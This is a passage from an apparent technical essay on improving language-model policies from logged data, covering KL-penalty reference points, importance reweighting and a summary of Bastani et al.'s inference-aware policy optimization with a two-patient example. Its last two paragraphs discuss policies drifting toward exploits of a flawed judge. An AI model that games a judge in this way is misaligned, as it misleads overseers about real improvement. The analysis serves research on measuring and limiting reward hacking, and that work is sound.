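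Most of this improvement may come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the weights. At each stage, the method also measures the penalty from the current policy instead of the original model. In a single run that made only this change, without retraining the reward model, the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Weights closer to the true ones, with powers of up to 0.03, did no better in other single runs.

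The clearest evidence for reweighting comes from a small test in which the policy chose points on a plane and the experimenters used the full importance weights. Ordinary training improved the true reward and then made it worse, while retraining with the weights brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds. So reweighting can help when the policy moves a moderate distance and the old data still cover its choices. The language-model results show that the whole procedure produces better policies, but they give little evidence about the importance weights and don't show whether anyone can evaluate those policies from the old log. Moving the reference point for the penalty may make that evaluation harder, since it lets the policy go further from the model that produced the labels.

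*Choosing a policy that can be tested on the log.* *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) presents a method for choosing a policy that takes its later evaluation into account. It studies treatment decisions, where a team will estimate a policy's improvement by weighting recorded outcomes. The z-score is this estimate divided by its standard error, and a high value is strong evidence of a real improvement. The method finds the policies for which raising either the expected improvement or the expected z-score would lower the other.

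For example, suppose two patients each had a 50% chance of treatment in the recorded data, and treatment raises the average outcome from −1 to 1 for both. The standard deviation of outcomes is 1 for the first patient and 0.1 for the second. Always treating both patients improves the average outcome by 1, but the expected z-score is only 2. The policy that is easiest to confirm always treats the second patient and raises the first patient's chance of treatment only to 50.5%. Its improvement is about half as large, but its expected z-score is 10.

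In general, the policy with the highest z-score moves each treatment probability in proportion to the expected benefit divided by the variance of its weighted estimate, and stops when the first probability reaches 0 or 1. Up to that point, the improvement and its standard error grow at the same rate, so the z-score stays constant. Using a new language model for only 1% of requests and the old one for the rest therefore doesn't raise the z-score, since the improvement and its standard error would both be a hundredth as large.

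The method could protect against exploits because it penalizes large weights. Under a KL penalty, a response's weight grows exponentially with its judge score. In the formula that Bastani and colleagues derive, the growth is linear if all responses to a prompt have the same mean squared reward. Each response's weight is then 1 plus a constant times its predicted advantage over the average. Suppose the worst response to a prompt scores 0.4 below average and an exploit scores 0.3 above. The worst response's probability reaches zero when the constant is 2.5, which gives the exploit a weight of 1.75, compared with 600,000 in the rare-exploit example. The new model would still write fewer than two exploits per million responses.

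However, that policy also makes little use of excellent responses that the old model rarely wrote. A team that wants a larger improvement has to accept a lower z-score and larger weights. The theory also assumes that the average reward of each option is known, but in practice a prediction model has to estimate it. If that model is an exploited judge, a team seeking larger gains will move towards the exploits while expecting a real improvement.
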